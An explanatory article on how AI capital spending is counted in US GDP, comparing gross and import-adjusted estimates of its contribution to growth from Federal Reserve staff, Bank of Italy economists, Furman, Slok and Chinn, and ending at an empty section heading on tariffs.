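# AI investment, economic growth and what central banks say

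## How AI spending enters GDP

AI investment, or AI capital expenditure, is spending on long-lived assets for artificial intelligence: data centers, servers and their chips, networking, power supply and software. In the United States, much of it comes from a few hyperscalers, which are very large data center operators such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. It has grown so fast that economists, investors and central banks now argue over how much of US economic growth depends on it, with published estimates ranging from almost none to nearly all.

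Much of that disagreement is about accounting. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services that an economy produces in a given period. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, has no separate line for AI, and a lot of AI equipment is imported. Anyone estimating AI's contribution to GDP therefore has to choose which lines to add up and how to treat imports, so two careful people can get very different results from the same data.

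### The GDP identity

The textbook equation, as in St. Louis Fed's *How Do Imports Affect GDP?* (2018), adds up spending by type:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is household consumption. I is private investment, which covers new buildings, machinery and equipment, new homes, and additions to inventories. G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. The equation is an identity, which means it is true by definition. It is useful for bookkeeping, but it cannot establish cause and effect on its own.

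AI investment by companies goes into I. BEA's *Chapter 6* (2019), part of the agency's handbook of methods, has the rules for sorting it. The main test is whether an asset has been produced and will serve in production for more than a year. For a data center the sorting comes out roughly like this:

| Part of the data center | Where it goes in the accounts |
|---|---|
| Building, with the wiring, plumbing and similar systems built into it | Investment in structures |
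| Privately built power plants and power lines | Investment in structures |
| Servers, including their chips, and networking gear | Investment in equipment |
| Software, bought or written in-house | Investment in intellectual property products |
| Research and development | Investment in intellectual property products |
| Chips and other parts for repairs | Not investment |
| Land | Not investment, since nobody produced it |

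BEA counts structures in the United States regardless of who owns them, and equipment and software in the United States regardless of where they were made. It leaves out what US companies build in other countries, so a data center that Microsoft builds in Ireland is in Microsoft's capital expenditure but not in US investment. This gap is large. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), quotes Microsoft's president as promising only that "more than half" of some $80 billion for AI data centers in fiscal 2025 would go to the United States.

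None of the lines in the table is specific to AI. The usual stand-in is BEA's category "information processing equipment and software," which includes ordinary office laptops and payroll programs but excludes data center buildings. Software investment is about three times as large as computer investment, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, so growth in ordinary business software can be mistaken for growth in AI investment.

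Other defensible measures of AI investment give different totals. Federal Reserve staff members Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, combine spending on software, data center construction, power facilities and computers. They acknowledge that the power category includes grid spending for factories and utilities with no connection to AI, and they exclude communication equipment because it would bring in mobile phone and broadcasting gear. The research group Epoch AI excludes software, counts only computer spending above the earlier trend, and adds data center construction and its own estimate for networking.

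A finished data center enters GDP again through the services it sells. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption, and computing power that a foreign firm rents from a US site counts as an export. When an AI company rents computing power to train a new model, Carpinelli and colleagues note, the expense can count as research and development, which is part of investment. But when an ordinary business buys AI services to make its own product, the accounts treat them as an intermediate input and count their value only as part of that product. Estimates of AI investment leave out most of these sales.

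### Why an imported server adds about zero

Buying a server from abroad doesn't make GDP smaller, because GDP measures domestic production and the server was never part of it. Many readers conclude that imports do reduce GDP from a standard phrase in BEA's news releases. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) uses it: "Imports, which are a subtraction in the calculation of GDP, increased."

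Statisticians subtract imports because tracking the origin of every item that households, firms and governments buy would be very hard. Noahpinion's *Imports do not subtract from GDP* explains that it is much easier to count all the spending first and take imports out at the end. The minus sign on M removes foreign output already counted in C, I or G.

A hypothetical data center costs $100 million, including $60 million for imported servers. The other $40 million pays for construction, electrical work and software, all produced in the United States.

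| Illustrative example, $ million | US-made part | Imported servers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment (I) | +40 | +60 | +100 |
| Imports (M) | 0 | +60 | +60 |
| GDP (I − M) | +40 | 0 | +40 |

A gross estimate of AI's role would use the 100, which measures demand by counting all the investment, wherever the equipment was made. An import-adjusted estimate would use the 40, which measures US production. Both numbers are right, but it is a mistake to put the 100 next to GDP growth and call it AI's share, because GDP counts only US production. James Hamilton made the same distinction about the third quarter of 2026 in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), describing AI investment's contribution as big and its net contribution, after imports, as "more modest".

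The zero is only approximate, because US firms earn something for shipping and installing the servers, and that is domestic output. Many goods are also partly foreign. In an example from the St. Louis Fed, a US factory builds a $30,000 car with $10,000 of imported parts, and GDP rises by $20,000. Likewise, if a Texas plant assembles servers from Taiwanese chips, only the assembly adds to GDP. In principle, timing should matter little, because servers in a distributor's warehouse count as inventories, which are also part of I.

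Classification errors can distort GDP more. Carpinelli and colleagues worry that statisticians may sometimes record AI servers as intermediate inputs instead of long-lived equipment. In the example above, investment (I) would then rise by 40 while imports (M) still rose by 60, and the project would appear to cut GDP by 20. They also point out that a US chip designer earns part of the price of a server assembled abroad. Unless the accounts record that income as an export of services, subtracting the full value of the import also subtracts some American output.

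Imports can lower GDP indirectly. Econofact's *Fact check* gives the example of an imported good that replaces a domestic one. If a company buys a foreign server instead of a US-made one, US production is lower than it would otherwise have been. Applying this to AI requires evidence that a US-made server was available.

Even professionals often word this point loosely. Federal Reserve staff once called net exports (X − M) "a significant drag on real GDP growth", and Econlib's *FOMC Staff Is Wrong or Sloppy* objected that imports are not in GDP. The objection is right that imports do not themselves reduce GDP, but "drag" is a normal description of the net exports line in a growth table. When the word appears in a discussion of AI, it helps to look for the investment line that the imports offset.

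### Contributions to growth and annualized rates

Most claims about AI and growth rest on a figure called a contribution to growth: the percentage points of GDP growth that the accounts assign to one component. To a close approximation,

contribution = share of GDP in the previous period × growth rate of the component

If a component makes up 2 percent of GDP and grows by 25 percent, it contributes 0.5 percentage points to GDP growth. BEA's *Chapter 4* gives the exact formula, which multiplies the change in the component's quantity by an average of its old price and its new price, with general inflation removed from the new price. The result is divided by the previous period's GDP, valued in the same way. Contributions calculated this way add up to total GDP growth.

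Subtracting one inflation-adjusted dollar series from another gives a different result. BEA warns that those dollar levels overstate the importance of computers and other high-tech equipment, whose output has grown fast and whose prices have fallen sharply. Unofficial calculations of "GDP without AI" are prone to this error.

A contribution depends on how much investment *changes*. Its level can be enormous and the contribution still zero. Here is an invented economy whose GDP stays close to $30 trillion:

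| Illustrative year | AI investment | Change | Gross contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 billion | | |
| 2 | $700 billion | +$300 billion | 1.0 point |
| 3 | $1,000 billion | +$300 billion | 1.0 point |
| 4 | $1,000 billion | 0 | 0 |

In year 4, companies spend two and a half times what they spent in year 1, and every builder and electrician on the projects still has work, but AI investment adds nothing to growth because spending is no higher than in year 3. To keep adding a full percentage point to growth, spending has to rise by another $300 billion every year. If imports made up a steady 60 percent of the spending, the import-adjusted contribution in years 2 and 3 would be 0.4 points.

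US quarterly figures need one more translation, because BEA publishes most of them at an annualized rate: what a quarter's growth would come to if it continued for a year. The formula, from BEA, compounds the quarterly change four times:

annualized rate = ((this quarter ÷ last quarter)⁴ − 1) × 100

A rise from $100 to $105 in one quarter is 5 percent at a quarterly rate and 21.6 percent at an annualized rate. The difference is smaller for GDP as a whole, which grew at an annualized 3.4 percent, or 0.8 percent for the quarter itself, according to BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Annualized rates can be very misleading for fast-growing components. US investment in computers grew at an annualized 104 percent in the first quarter of 2025, on the figures that Carpinelli and colleagues use, but this means companies raised their purchases by a little under 20 percent that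 quarter, not that they doubled them.

Contributions to growth are also annualized, so a contribution of one percentage point in a quarter means that the component raised GDP by about a quarter of a percent. BEA also multiplies a quarter's spending by four before publishing the dollar figure, so that figure is comparable with a company's quarterly accounts only after it is divided by four.

BEA also revises its figures after publication. Within a month of its first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, it had raised its growth figure from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, mainly because of higher figures for investment and consumer spending. Shares of growth calculated from the first estimate in October were therefore out of date by late November.

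### Three meanings of "propping up"

People who say AI is propping up the US economy may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The simplest claim is that AI investment accounts for a large share of measured growth. Economists can settle this from the national accounts once they have fixed the categories, the period and the treatment of imports. The best-known figure comes from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who calculated that information processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of GDP and 92 percent of its growth in the first half of 2025 (Hill, 2025, *Data center investment drives US economy growth*). A small category can have a huge share of growth when it is growing quickly and the rest of the economy, on balance, is not. These shares become erratic when total growth is low, because some components can subtract from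 growth and several others can each account for more than half of net growth. When GDP shrinks, as it did in the first quarter of 2025, a share of growth has no sensible meaning.

A stronger claim is that growth would have been lower without AI spending. Furman did not think his own figure showed that the economy would have stood still without the AI boom. Hill quotes him as calling that "probably not the case", since interest rates would probably have been lower. Cheaper borrowing might have led to more house building. The loss of other investment when one kind of spending raises interest rates or takes up workers and materials is called crowding out, and it makes AI's true effect smaller than its contribution. Other effects work in the opposite direction. If enthusiasm about AI raises share prices and shareholders spend more as a result, the accounts record that spending as consumption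 rather than AI investment. Nobody has observed the economy without AI spending, so economists need a model or a good comparison to test the claim, and the answer will depend on their assumptions.

Another claim is that the economy would suffer if AI spending fell. The damage would depend largely on the level of spending, but also on how much of the cut would fall on foreign suppliers, who has lent money against the data centers, and how households would react to a fall in share prices. The economy's dependence on AI spending can increase while AI's share of growth shrinks. In Year 4 of the table above, for example, AI spending contributes nothing to growth but is as high as it has ever been. Evidence about this dependence comes from balance sheets, past investment booms and worked scenarios, while last quarter's growth figures provide little.

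### What central banks publish

A central bank sets a short-term interest rate, the policy rate, to keep inflation low and stable. The Federal Reserve must also support employment, and most central banks watch for threats to the financial system. Their documents on AI differ in purpose and authority. A policy statement is a short text, released with each interest rate decision, that gives the committee's agreed position, so a mention of AI there would be significant. Minutes come out later (after three weeks for the Federal Open Market Committee, or FOMC, which sets US rates) and record the range of views at the meeting along with a staff review of the economy. A view that the minutes attribute to "some participants" is not the position of the whole committee. A financial stability report describes weak points, such as high asset prices and heavy borrowing, and what could go wrong, without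 predicting that it will. Central bank economists also publish research under their own names, including the papers by Soto and colleagues and by Carpinelli and colleagues. Both carry a notice that the views in them are not necessarily those of the institution.

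## Estimates that count all AI investment

Most of the well-known claims that AI is driving US growth rest on gross estimates, which don't subtract imported equipment. These estimates are fairly similar in percentage points, at about one point of annual growth in 2025 and somewhat more in 2026. As shares of growth, they range from a little over a third to 92 percent, mostly because the economy grew at different rates in the quarters each author chose.

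### The main estimates

Jason Furman's 92 percent share of growth for the first half of 2025 converts to a contribution of about 1.1 percentage points. Hill reports his calculation that GDP without information processing equipment and software, which were 4 percent of the total, grew at an annual rate of 0.1 percent. If the other 96 percent of the economy supplied 8 percent of growth, and that came to about 0.1 points, then total growth was about 1.2 percent and the category added about 1.1 points. This is rough, because the 0.1 is rounded, but J.P. Morgan's estimate for AI-related capital spending in the same half-year is also 1.1 points. The two estimates are probably close to the same measurement, even though 92 percent sounds more alarming.

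Official data show something similar. Computers added 0.48 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.38 in the second, while software added 0.41 and 0.58, according to *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database. Their combined contribution averaged a little over 0.9 points across the two quarters, before counting any other equipment. Including data center construction would not change this much, since Advisor Perspectives (2025) put its increase over the past year at roughly 0.1 percent of GDP.

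Software supplied about half of the combined contribution in those two quarters, but nobody knows how much of that software was for AI. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* leaves software out and counts data centers, computers and communications equipment, because these seem to match most closely what companies report as capital expenditure.

The St. Louis Fed has made a more systematic estimate. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) measures how much the kinds of investment that AI requires (hardware, software, research and development, and data centers) contributed to real GDP growth up to the third quarter of 2025, and compares this with the dot-com era, from the mid-1990s to 2000. According to PeerLabs' *Signal Briefing* (2026), the paper found that AI-related categories contributed 0.97 percentage points in the first three quarters of 2025,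 compared with 0.81 points from information technology in 2000. The 0.97 figure does not deduct imports.

Rubinton and Patro's categories are broad. BEA's research and development category includes drug companies' laboratories as well as AI companies' training runs. A category's contribution also includes all of its growth, even the part that would have come from firms replacing old laptops. How much this inflates the AI figure depends on the baseline. Software added only 0.06 to 0.08 points in each of the last three quarters of 2024, so nearly all of its 2025 contribution was new compared with those quarters. S&P Global used a longer baseline, the trend from 2011 to 2022, and a list of categories that also included power construction. It estimated that spending above the trend made GDP about 0.5 percentage points larger in the second quarter of 2025. As worded, that estimate describes the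 size of GDP, not its growth rate, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.97 figure.

The most prominent recent estimate comes from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. Slok (2026) wrote in *The Daily Spark* on November 19, 2026, that AI investment had added roughly 1.3 percentage points to growth over the last three quarters, about 65 percent of the total, led by software and computers. He warned that his figures "do not net out imports" and that the net boost was "likely somewhat smaller." It may be much smaller, since Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) describes the contributions of AI investment and AI-related imports in the third quarter as about equal.

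Slok's figure of 1.3 points is cumulative over nine months, while BEA's headline figures are annualized. His figure comes to about 1.7 points at an annualized rate, well above the 1.1 points for early 2025. AI's contribution therefore seems to have risen between the two periods, while its share of growth fell from 92 percent to 65 percent.

Slok's estimate of 1.3 points looks high compared with total business investment. TrendForce's *United States* (2026), a page of BEA data, shows total business investment contributing 1.15 points to annualized growth in the second quarter and 1.78 in the third, on the advance estimate. Those two quarters amount to only 0.7 points of cumulative growth. For the total to reach 1.3, business investment would have had to contribute about 2.3 points in the first quarter, when the entire economy grew at 2.5 percent. If it contributed less, either non-AI business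 investment was shrinking, which is possible, or Slok's estimate is too large.

### The record by quarter

These claims draw on numbers like those in BEA's advance report on the third quarter of 2026, published on October 29. GDP grew at an annualized rate of 3.4 percent. Business investment grew at 12.7 percent, investment in information processing equipment at 37.4 percent and investment in software at 9.6 percent, as Wiseman (2026) reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. Housing investment fell at a 3.3 percent rate.

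In its second release, on November 25, BEA raised its estimate of GDP growth to 4.3 percent. The Chinese journalist Niu (2026) reports in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* that BEA also raised its estimates of growth in business investment, to 16.1 percent, and in equipment of all kinds, from 20.9 to 21.8 percent. Niu also gives 13.6 percent growth for intellectual property products, with software contributing 8.9 points of that. Software is roughly half of the category, so it must have grown at about 18 percent, about twice the advance figure.

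The table sets GDP growth beside the growth of computer and software investment. All figures are annualized percentage changes after inflation.

| Quarter | GDP | Computers | Software | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.1 | 103.7 | 18.8 | GDP: annual update, September 2026. Investment: April 2026 |
| Q2 2025 | 4.0 | 61.7 | 26.6 | GDP: annual update, September 2026. Investment: April 2026 |
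| Q3 2025 | 4.4 | 46.6 | 3.6 | All: April 2026 |
| Q4 2025 | 0.2 | 80.0 | 4.8 | GDP: annual update, September 2026. Investment: April 2026 |
| Q1 2026 | 2.5 | about 75 | about 22 | GDP: annual update, September 2026. Investment: May 2026 |
| Q2 2026 | 2.2 | 10 or more (all equipment) | about 9 (all intellectual property) | GDP: annual update, September 2026. Investment: November 2026 |
| Q3 2026, advance | 3.4 | 37.4 (all information processing equipment) | 9.6 | All: October 2026 |
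| Q3 2026, second | 4.3 | 21.8 (all equipment) | about 18 | All: November 2026 |

The GDP figures for 2025 are from Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, except the 4.4 figure, which BEA published in April. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) covers the first two quarters of 2026. The 2025 growth rates for computers are from FRED's *Real Gross Private Domestic Investment*, and those for software are from the matching FRED series. For the first quarter of 2026, the 75 percent figure is calculated from the year-on-year changes in FRED, and the 22 percent figure from FRED's *Real private fixed investment, chained quantity index*. The broad figures for the second quarter are from Niu.

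The table mixes releases, which could matter. The September update opened every quarter from the start of 2021 to the first quarter of 2026 to revision, according to BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates* (2026). Investment figures from April and May predate that update. The 4.4 percent for the third quarter of 2025 is almost certainly out of date too, because Niu describes this year's 4.3 percent as the fastest growth since late 2023, which could only be true if the update lowered the 4.4. BEA's figures for the latest quarter are also provisional, and a third estimate is due on December 23, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026).

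Even so, the table suggests that AI investment doesn't determine how fast the US economy grows from one quarter to the next. Computer investment grew fastest in the first quarter of 2025 and second fastest in the fourth, but GDP hardly grew in either quarter. In the third quarter, computer and software investment both had their weakest growth of the year, while GDP grew strongly. Imports, inventories, government spending and other influences on GDP each explain part of this mismatch. AI may still be adding a lot to growth on average.

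Investment in information processing equipment is a poor proxy for investment in computers, because the category also includes telephone equipment, medical scanners and laboratory instruments. In the second quarter of 2025, the category grew at 11.7 percent while computers grew at 61.7 percent, according to FRED. Computers outpaced the category in every quarter of that year, so the category's 37.4 percent growth in the latest advance report probably understates how fast companies were buying servers.

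### What a gross estimate measures

Gross estimates are good evidence of demand. After inflation, computer investment grew 34 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2025 and 65 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. These year-on-year figures are much less volatile than the annualized ones, and they show that the boom was speeding up. In current dollars, investment in information processing equipment and software rose from an annual rate of $1,311 billion to $1,562 billion between the same two quarters, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software*. The gross figure is the right one for measuring how much AI adds to orders for chips and servers, or to companies' need for finance, because an imported server costs its buyer as much as a domestic one.

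Counting all AI investment overstates its contribution to US production, because part of the money goes abroad. The gross figure is also a poor guide to how much the economy would have grown without AI, because subtracting AI spending doesn't remove the boom's effects on interest rates, wages and share prices. The newsletter Platypus Economics attributes more than three-fifths of US growth over five quarters to AI-related spending, which it puts at 4 to 5 percent of the economy. It warns, as Furman did, that this is an accounting calculation, not a clean estimate of what would have happened without AI.

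### Why shares of growth are unstable

Shares of growth become erratic when total growth is close to zero, as it was in early 2025. Computers and software together added 0.89 percentage points to growth in the first quarter and 0.96 in the second, while GDP growth rose from 0.1 percent to 4 percent on current figures. Their share of growth therefore fell from around 900 percent to 24 percent. Until the annual update in September 2026, BEA's figures showed GDP shrinking slightly in the first quarter, which made the share negative.

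Furman's half-year average smooths out these swings but is still sensitive to them. His figures imply total growth of about 1.2 percent, while BEA's current figures for the two quarters average about 2 percent. If the contribution were still 1.1 points, this difference of less than one percentage point would lower the share of growth from 92 percent to about 54 percent. This is not a corrected version of his estimate, because the update also opened the investment figures to revision.

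Adding a quarter has a similar effect. Rubinton and Patro's estimate of 0.97 percentage points covers the first three quarters of 2025, including the third quarter, when GDP grew at more than 4 percent. This contribution is only slightly smaller than the one that Furman's 92 percent is based on, but it is a little over a third of growth on the GDP figures in the table.

AI's estimated share of GDP growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 rose even though the estimate of AI spending fell. BEA first estimated GDP growth at 1.4 percent, then revised it to 0.7. With that revision, the estimated increase in spending on information processing equipment, software, and research and development fell from $81.1 billion to $74.1 billion, according to the economics blog MishTalk. Because the estimate of total growth halved, these categories' share of growth still rose by more than 80 percent. BEA later lowered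 its GDP growth estimate to 0.5 percent and then to 0.2, which would push the share up again.

Political claims can go out of date in the same way. In May 2026 David Sacks, who had stepped down in March as President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, wrote that "In Q1, AI was already 75% of GDP growth," as Fortune (2026) reported. BEA's estimate of first-quarter growth was then 2.0 percent, so 75 percent would mean a contribution of 1.5 points. Here is what happens to the share if that contribution stays fixed while BEA revises GDP:

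| BEA release for Q1 2026 | GDP growth, % | Share if AI added 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Advance estimate | 2.0 | 75% |
| Second estimate | 1.6 | 94% |
| Third estimate | 2.1 | 71% |
| Annual update | 2.5 | 60% |

The first two growth rates are from MishTalk's *Significant Negative Revisions to First-Quarter 2026 GDP* (2026), and the others are from BEA releases. Slok's 65 percent has the same weakness, because he published it six days before BEA raised third-quarter growth to 4.3 percent. That change lifts cumulative growth over his three quarters from about 2.0 to 2.2 percent. If AI still contributed 1.3 points, its share would be 58 percent. BEA also raised its figure for AI investment in that release, so the updated share is probably higher.

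Faster growth makes these shares steadier, but they still don't have to add up to 100 percent. In the third quarter of 2026, by Niu's figures, net exports subtracted 3.2 points from growth. Growth was 4.3 percent, so the other components added about 7.5 points, or about 175 percent of the total. Consumer spending makes up roughly two-thirds of GDP and grew at 4.2 percent, so it could account for about two-thirds of growth in a quarter when AI investment could also account for a large part. Both shares would be correct, even if together they came to more than 100 percent.

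A gross estimate makes more sense as a share of demand, since demand also includes imported goods. BEA publishes a measure of private demand called "real final sales to private domestic purchasers," the sum of consumer spending and private fixed investment. It grew at 4.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 5.8 percent in the third. GDP grew at 2.2 percent in the second quarter. If AI investment added one percentage point that quarter, it would account for 45 percent of GDP growth but about a quarter of the growth in private demand.

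## Estimates that subtract imported equipment

Import-adjusted estimates, which leave out equipment made abroad, are smaller than gross estimates and can differ a lot even for the same quarter. For the first three quarters of 2025, estimates by Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve average about 0.6 percentage points of annualized growth, while those by Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy average about 0.4. Menzie Chinn, a University of Wisconsin economist who writes for Econbrowser, estimates roughly zero for the third quarter of 2026. All three sets of estimates use BEA data, but they subtract different imports and weight them differently.

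### How the Federal Reserve staff note works

Soto and colleagues add up the contributions of four kinds of investment: software, data center construction, power facilities, and computers and peripheral equipment, including servers. They then add the contribution of net exports of computers, peripherals and parts, which is usually negative. The advantage of using net exports instead of imports is that a US-made part that goes to Mexico and comes back inside a server largely cancels out, because it counts once as an export and once as an import.

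For each component, Soto and colleagues use an approximation that can be written like this:

contribution = 100 × s₀ × 4r + 100 × s₁ × [(1 + g)⁴ − 1 − 4g]

Here s₀ is the component's share of GDP in the previous quarter and s₁ is its share in the current quarter, both in current dollars. Over the quarter, the component grows by r and GDP grows by g, both after inflation.

The part before the plus sign is the usual share times growth, with the quarter's growth multiplied by four to annualize it. BEA compounds the growth instead, which gives a slightly higher number, and the rest of the formula divides the difference among the components. When GDP grows at 2.1 percent, the difference is less than 0.02 points for the whole economy, and computers account for about a hundredth of that, which is too little to matter much here.

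At the end of 2025, for example, companies were buying computers at an annual rate of $325 billion, a little over 1 percent of GDP. Their purchases then grew by about 15 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Multiplying that growth by four to roughly annualize it, then by the 1 percent share, gives a contribution to annualized GDP growth of about 0.6 percentage points. The published figure is 0.59.

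Trade needs another step. BEA's tables don't separate imports that go into investment from imports that go to consumers, so subtracting all computer imports would also subtract laptops that households bought. To allow for this, Soto and colleagues multiply the trade share s₀ by a weight:

w = capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods)

Capital goods here exclude vehicles, and consumer goods exclude food and vehicles. Imports have one weight and exports another. Suppose computer imports are 1 percent of GDP and rise by 20 percent in a quarter. Subtracting them in full would take 0.8 points off annualized growth. With a weight of 0.6, the subtraction is 0.48 points.

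This weight is crude because it depends on trade in everything from aircraft to clothing. If Americans imported more medicine, the weight would fall and AI's import-adjusted contribution would rise, even if server purchases stayed the same. Businesses buy nearly all servers, so the method probably subtracts too little in a boom led by servers.

These are the results, in percentage points of annualized growth, from Soto and colleagues. The averages and the totals are calculated from their figures.

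| Quarter | Software | Computers | Data centers and power | Net trade in computers | Import-adjusted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.08 | −0.49 | 0.50 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| Q3 2025 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| Q4 2025 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.06 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| Q1 2026 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.06 | −0.45 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.05 | −0.31 | 0.56 |

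In the first quarter of 2026, the four kinds of investment added 1.18 percentage points to GDP growth and net imports subtracted 0.45, leaving 0.73. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* compares this with GDP growth of 2.1 percent, so AI's share was about 35 percent. In the last quarter of 2025, the same kinds of investment added 0.75 points and net imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. That was still more than a quarter of GDP growth, which BEA then estimated at 0.5 percent.

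The five-quarter average is more informative than any single quarter. GDP growth averaged about 2.0 percent, based on the figures BEA had published before its September update. After subtracting net imports, AI contributed an average of 0.56 percentage points, or about 27 percent of growth, compared with 43 percent before the subtraction.

Software makes up more than 60 percent of the contribution that remains after imports are subtracted. Net imports offset about two-thirds of the contribution from computers, and construction adds very little. Without software, the average import-adjusted contribution would be about 0.2 points. The size of AI's import-adjusted contribution therefore depends mainly on how much of the growth in software investment is related to AI, and Soto and colleagues count all of it.

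### Why the same note also yields 0.63

In July, Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* reported the note's result for the first quarter of 2026 as 0.63 points out of 1.6 percent growth, not 0.73 points out of 2.1 percent. The 1.6 percent rate comes from BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026), published on May 28, and the 2.1 percent rate comes from the third estimate, published on June 25.

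The gap between 0.63 and 0.73 probably has the same cause. BEA attributed the June revision mainly to lower imports. If it revised computer imports down, less would be subtracted and AI's contribution would rise, consistent with the higher figure. BEA didn't specify in its summary which imports changed, so this isn't certain.

The two versions give similar shares of growth, 39 percent (0.63 out of 1.6) and 35 percent (0.73 out of 2.1). Combining figures from different releases can be misleading. Dividing 0.73 by 1.6 gives 46 percent, while dividing 0.63 by the 2.5 percent that BEA now reports for the quarter gives 25 percent. Dividing 0.73 by 2.5, which gives 29 percent, also mixes releases.

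### The Bank of Italy paper

Carpinelli and colleagues subtract technology imports from the whole category of information processing equipment and software. This cuts the category's contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from above 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The subtraction makes less difference in the next two quarters, leaving contributions of 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points.

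They put the average at around 20 percent of GDP growth over the nine months. Their rounded quarterly figures work out to about 15 percent, since they add up to 1.1 points and GDP growth in the three quarters was −0.6, 3.8 and 4.3 percent on the data they used, a total of 7.5. They also cite the investment bank Evercore ISI, whose results for the first half of 2025 were similar after subtracting imports. Without that subtraction, Evercore put the AI boom's contribution at 70 percent.

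Carpinelli and colleagues still call the import-adjusted contribution "spectacular" for a category that is about 4 percent of GDP. If the category had grown only as fast as the economy, it would have contributed about 0.1 points per quarter. But consumer spending contributed more than the category did in each of the three quarters, adding 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points.

For the first quarter of 2025, the Bank of Italy figure of 0.3 points is lower than the Federal Reserve staff figure of 0.50, although it counts more kinds of equipment. Private fixed investment is somewhat more than a sixth of GDP, and the technology category added 7.6 points to its growth that quarter, so the category's gross contribution to GDP growth must have been about 1.3 points. A net figure of 0.3 therefore implies subtracting about 1 point for imports, twice the 0.49 in the Federal Reserve staff note. A trade weight of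 about one-half in the note would explain the whole difference, though later data revisions and the note's allowance for exports could also contribute.

### A contribution of about zero in late 2026

On Econbrowser, Chinn compares computer and software investment with imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors in the third quarter of 2026. Based on BEA's November release, Chinn finds that the two made "about equal contributions" to GDP growth, in opposite directions. Both figures were higher than in the October data. Semiconductor imports were revised down, but computer imports were revised up by more.

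GDP grew at an annualized 4.3 percent that quarter, so on this accounting almost none of the growth came from AI investment. Chinn's figures aren't annualized, but annualizing a contribution of zero wouldn't change it. Slok's gross estimate was that AI accounted for about 65 percent of growth over the three quarters ending with that one.

*Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes AI investment as holding back US growth. It bases this on an estimate by analysts at the firm Euler that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter growth. That estimate leaves out the matching investment and inventories.

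A balance of exactly zero would be odd, though, because Chinn's comparison includes software in investment, and Americans write much of that software. According to Soto and colleagues, software investment added 0.53 points in the first quarter of 2026, when it grew at about 22 percent. It grew at about 18 percent in the third quarter, so it probably added a little over 0.4 points. For the total to be zero, imports of computers and chips must have subtracted about 0.4 points more than companies' purchases of computers added. Some of those imports must therefore have gone into warehouses, into other products or back abroad instead of into new US computers.

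### One quarter by two methods

Estimates for the first quarter of 2026 depend heavily on how they treat trade. In an August 2026 Econbrowser post, *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP*, Chinn compares investment in information equipment and software with imports of computers and semiconductors, and describes the effect on GDP growth as "a wash" except in the second quarter. Chinn's method therefore gives an effect of about zero for the first quarter, compared with 0.73 from Soto and colleagues.

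Giving trade less weight explains part of the gap. The table recalculates the 0.73 figure with net imports of computers counted in full. The result depends on the weight that Soto and colleagues applied, so the table shows it for three plausible values. As a simplification, it uses the same weight for imports and exports.

| Treatment of trade, Q1 2026 | Subtracted | Left of 1.18 points |
|---|---|---|
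| Nothing subtracted | 0 | 1.18 |
| Computers, down-weighted (the staff note) | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Computers in full, if the weight was 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Computers in full, if the weight was 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Computers in full, if the weight was 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.28 |

Removing the weight lowers the contribution to between 0.3 and 0.5 points. Subtracting semiconductors probably explains most of the gap between that and zero. The two methods also differ in smaller ways, since Chinn counts more types of equipment, leaves out construction and doesn't add back exports.

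An estimate that subtracts only imported computers counts the foreign chips in US-assembled servers as American output, which is a reason to subtract imported semiconductors too. But many imported chips go into cars, phones and factory machinery, so subtracting all of them would remove too much. The amounts are large enough to affect the estimate. The American Action Forum, a policy institute in Washington, estimates US imports of semiconductors and related components at around $241 billion in 2025, while companies' spending on computers averaged about $271 billion.

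A simple check that doesn't need trade data is to assume that every computer US companies bought was imported and that all the software and construction was American. Software, data centers and power facilities would then have contributed 0.59 points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, and an average of 0.40 points over the five quarters in Soto and colleagues' data.

This assumption understates hardware's contribution, because some assembly takes place in the United States, and overstates construction's, because data centers contain imported cooling and electrical equipment. Construction contributed so little that overstating it can't change the estimate much. Something else would therefore have to explain an average well below 0.4 points, such as a lot of foreign software in the total or a decision that much of the software isn't for AI. The staff note's average of 0.56 allows for some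 domestic production of computers, and is plausible if its trade weight isn't much too low.

### AI's share of imports and the tariff exemptions

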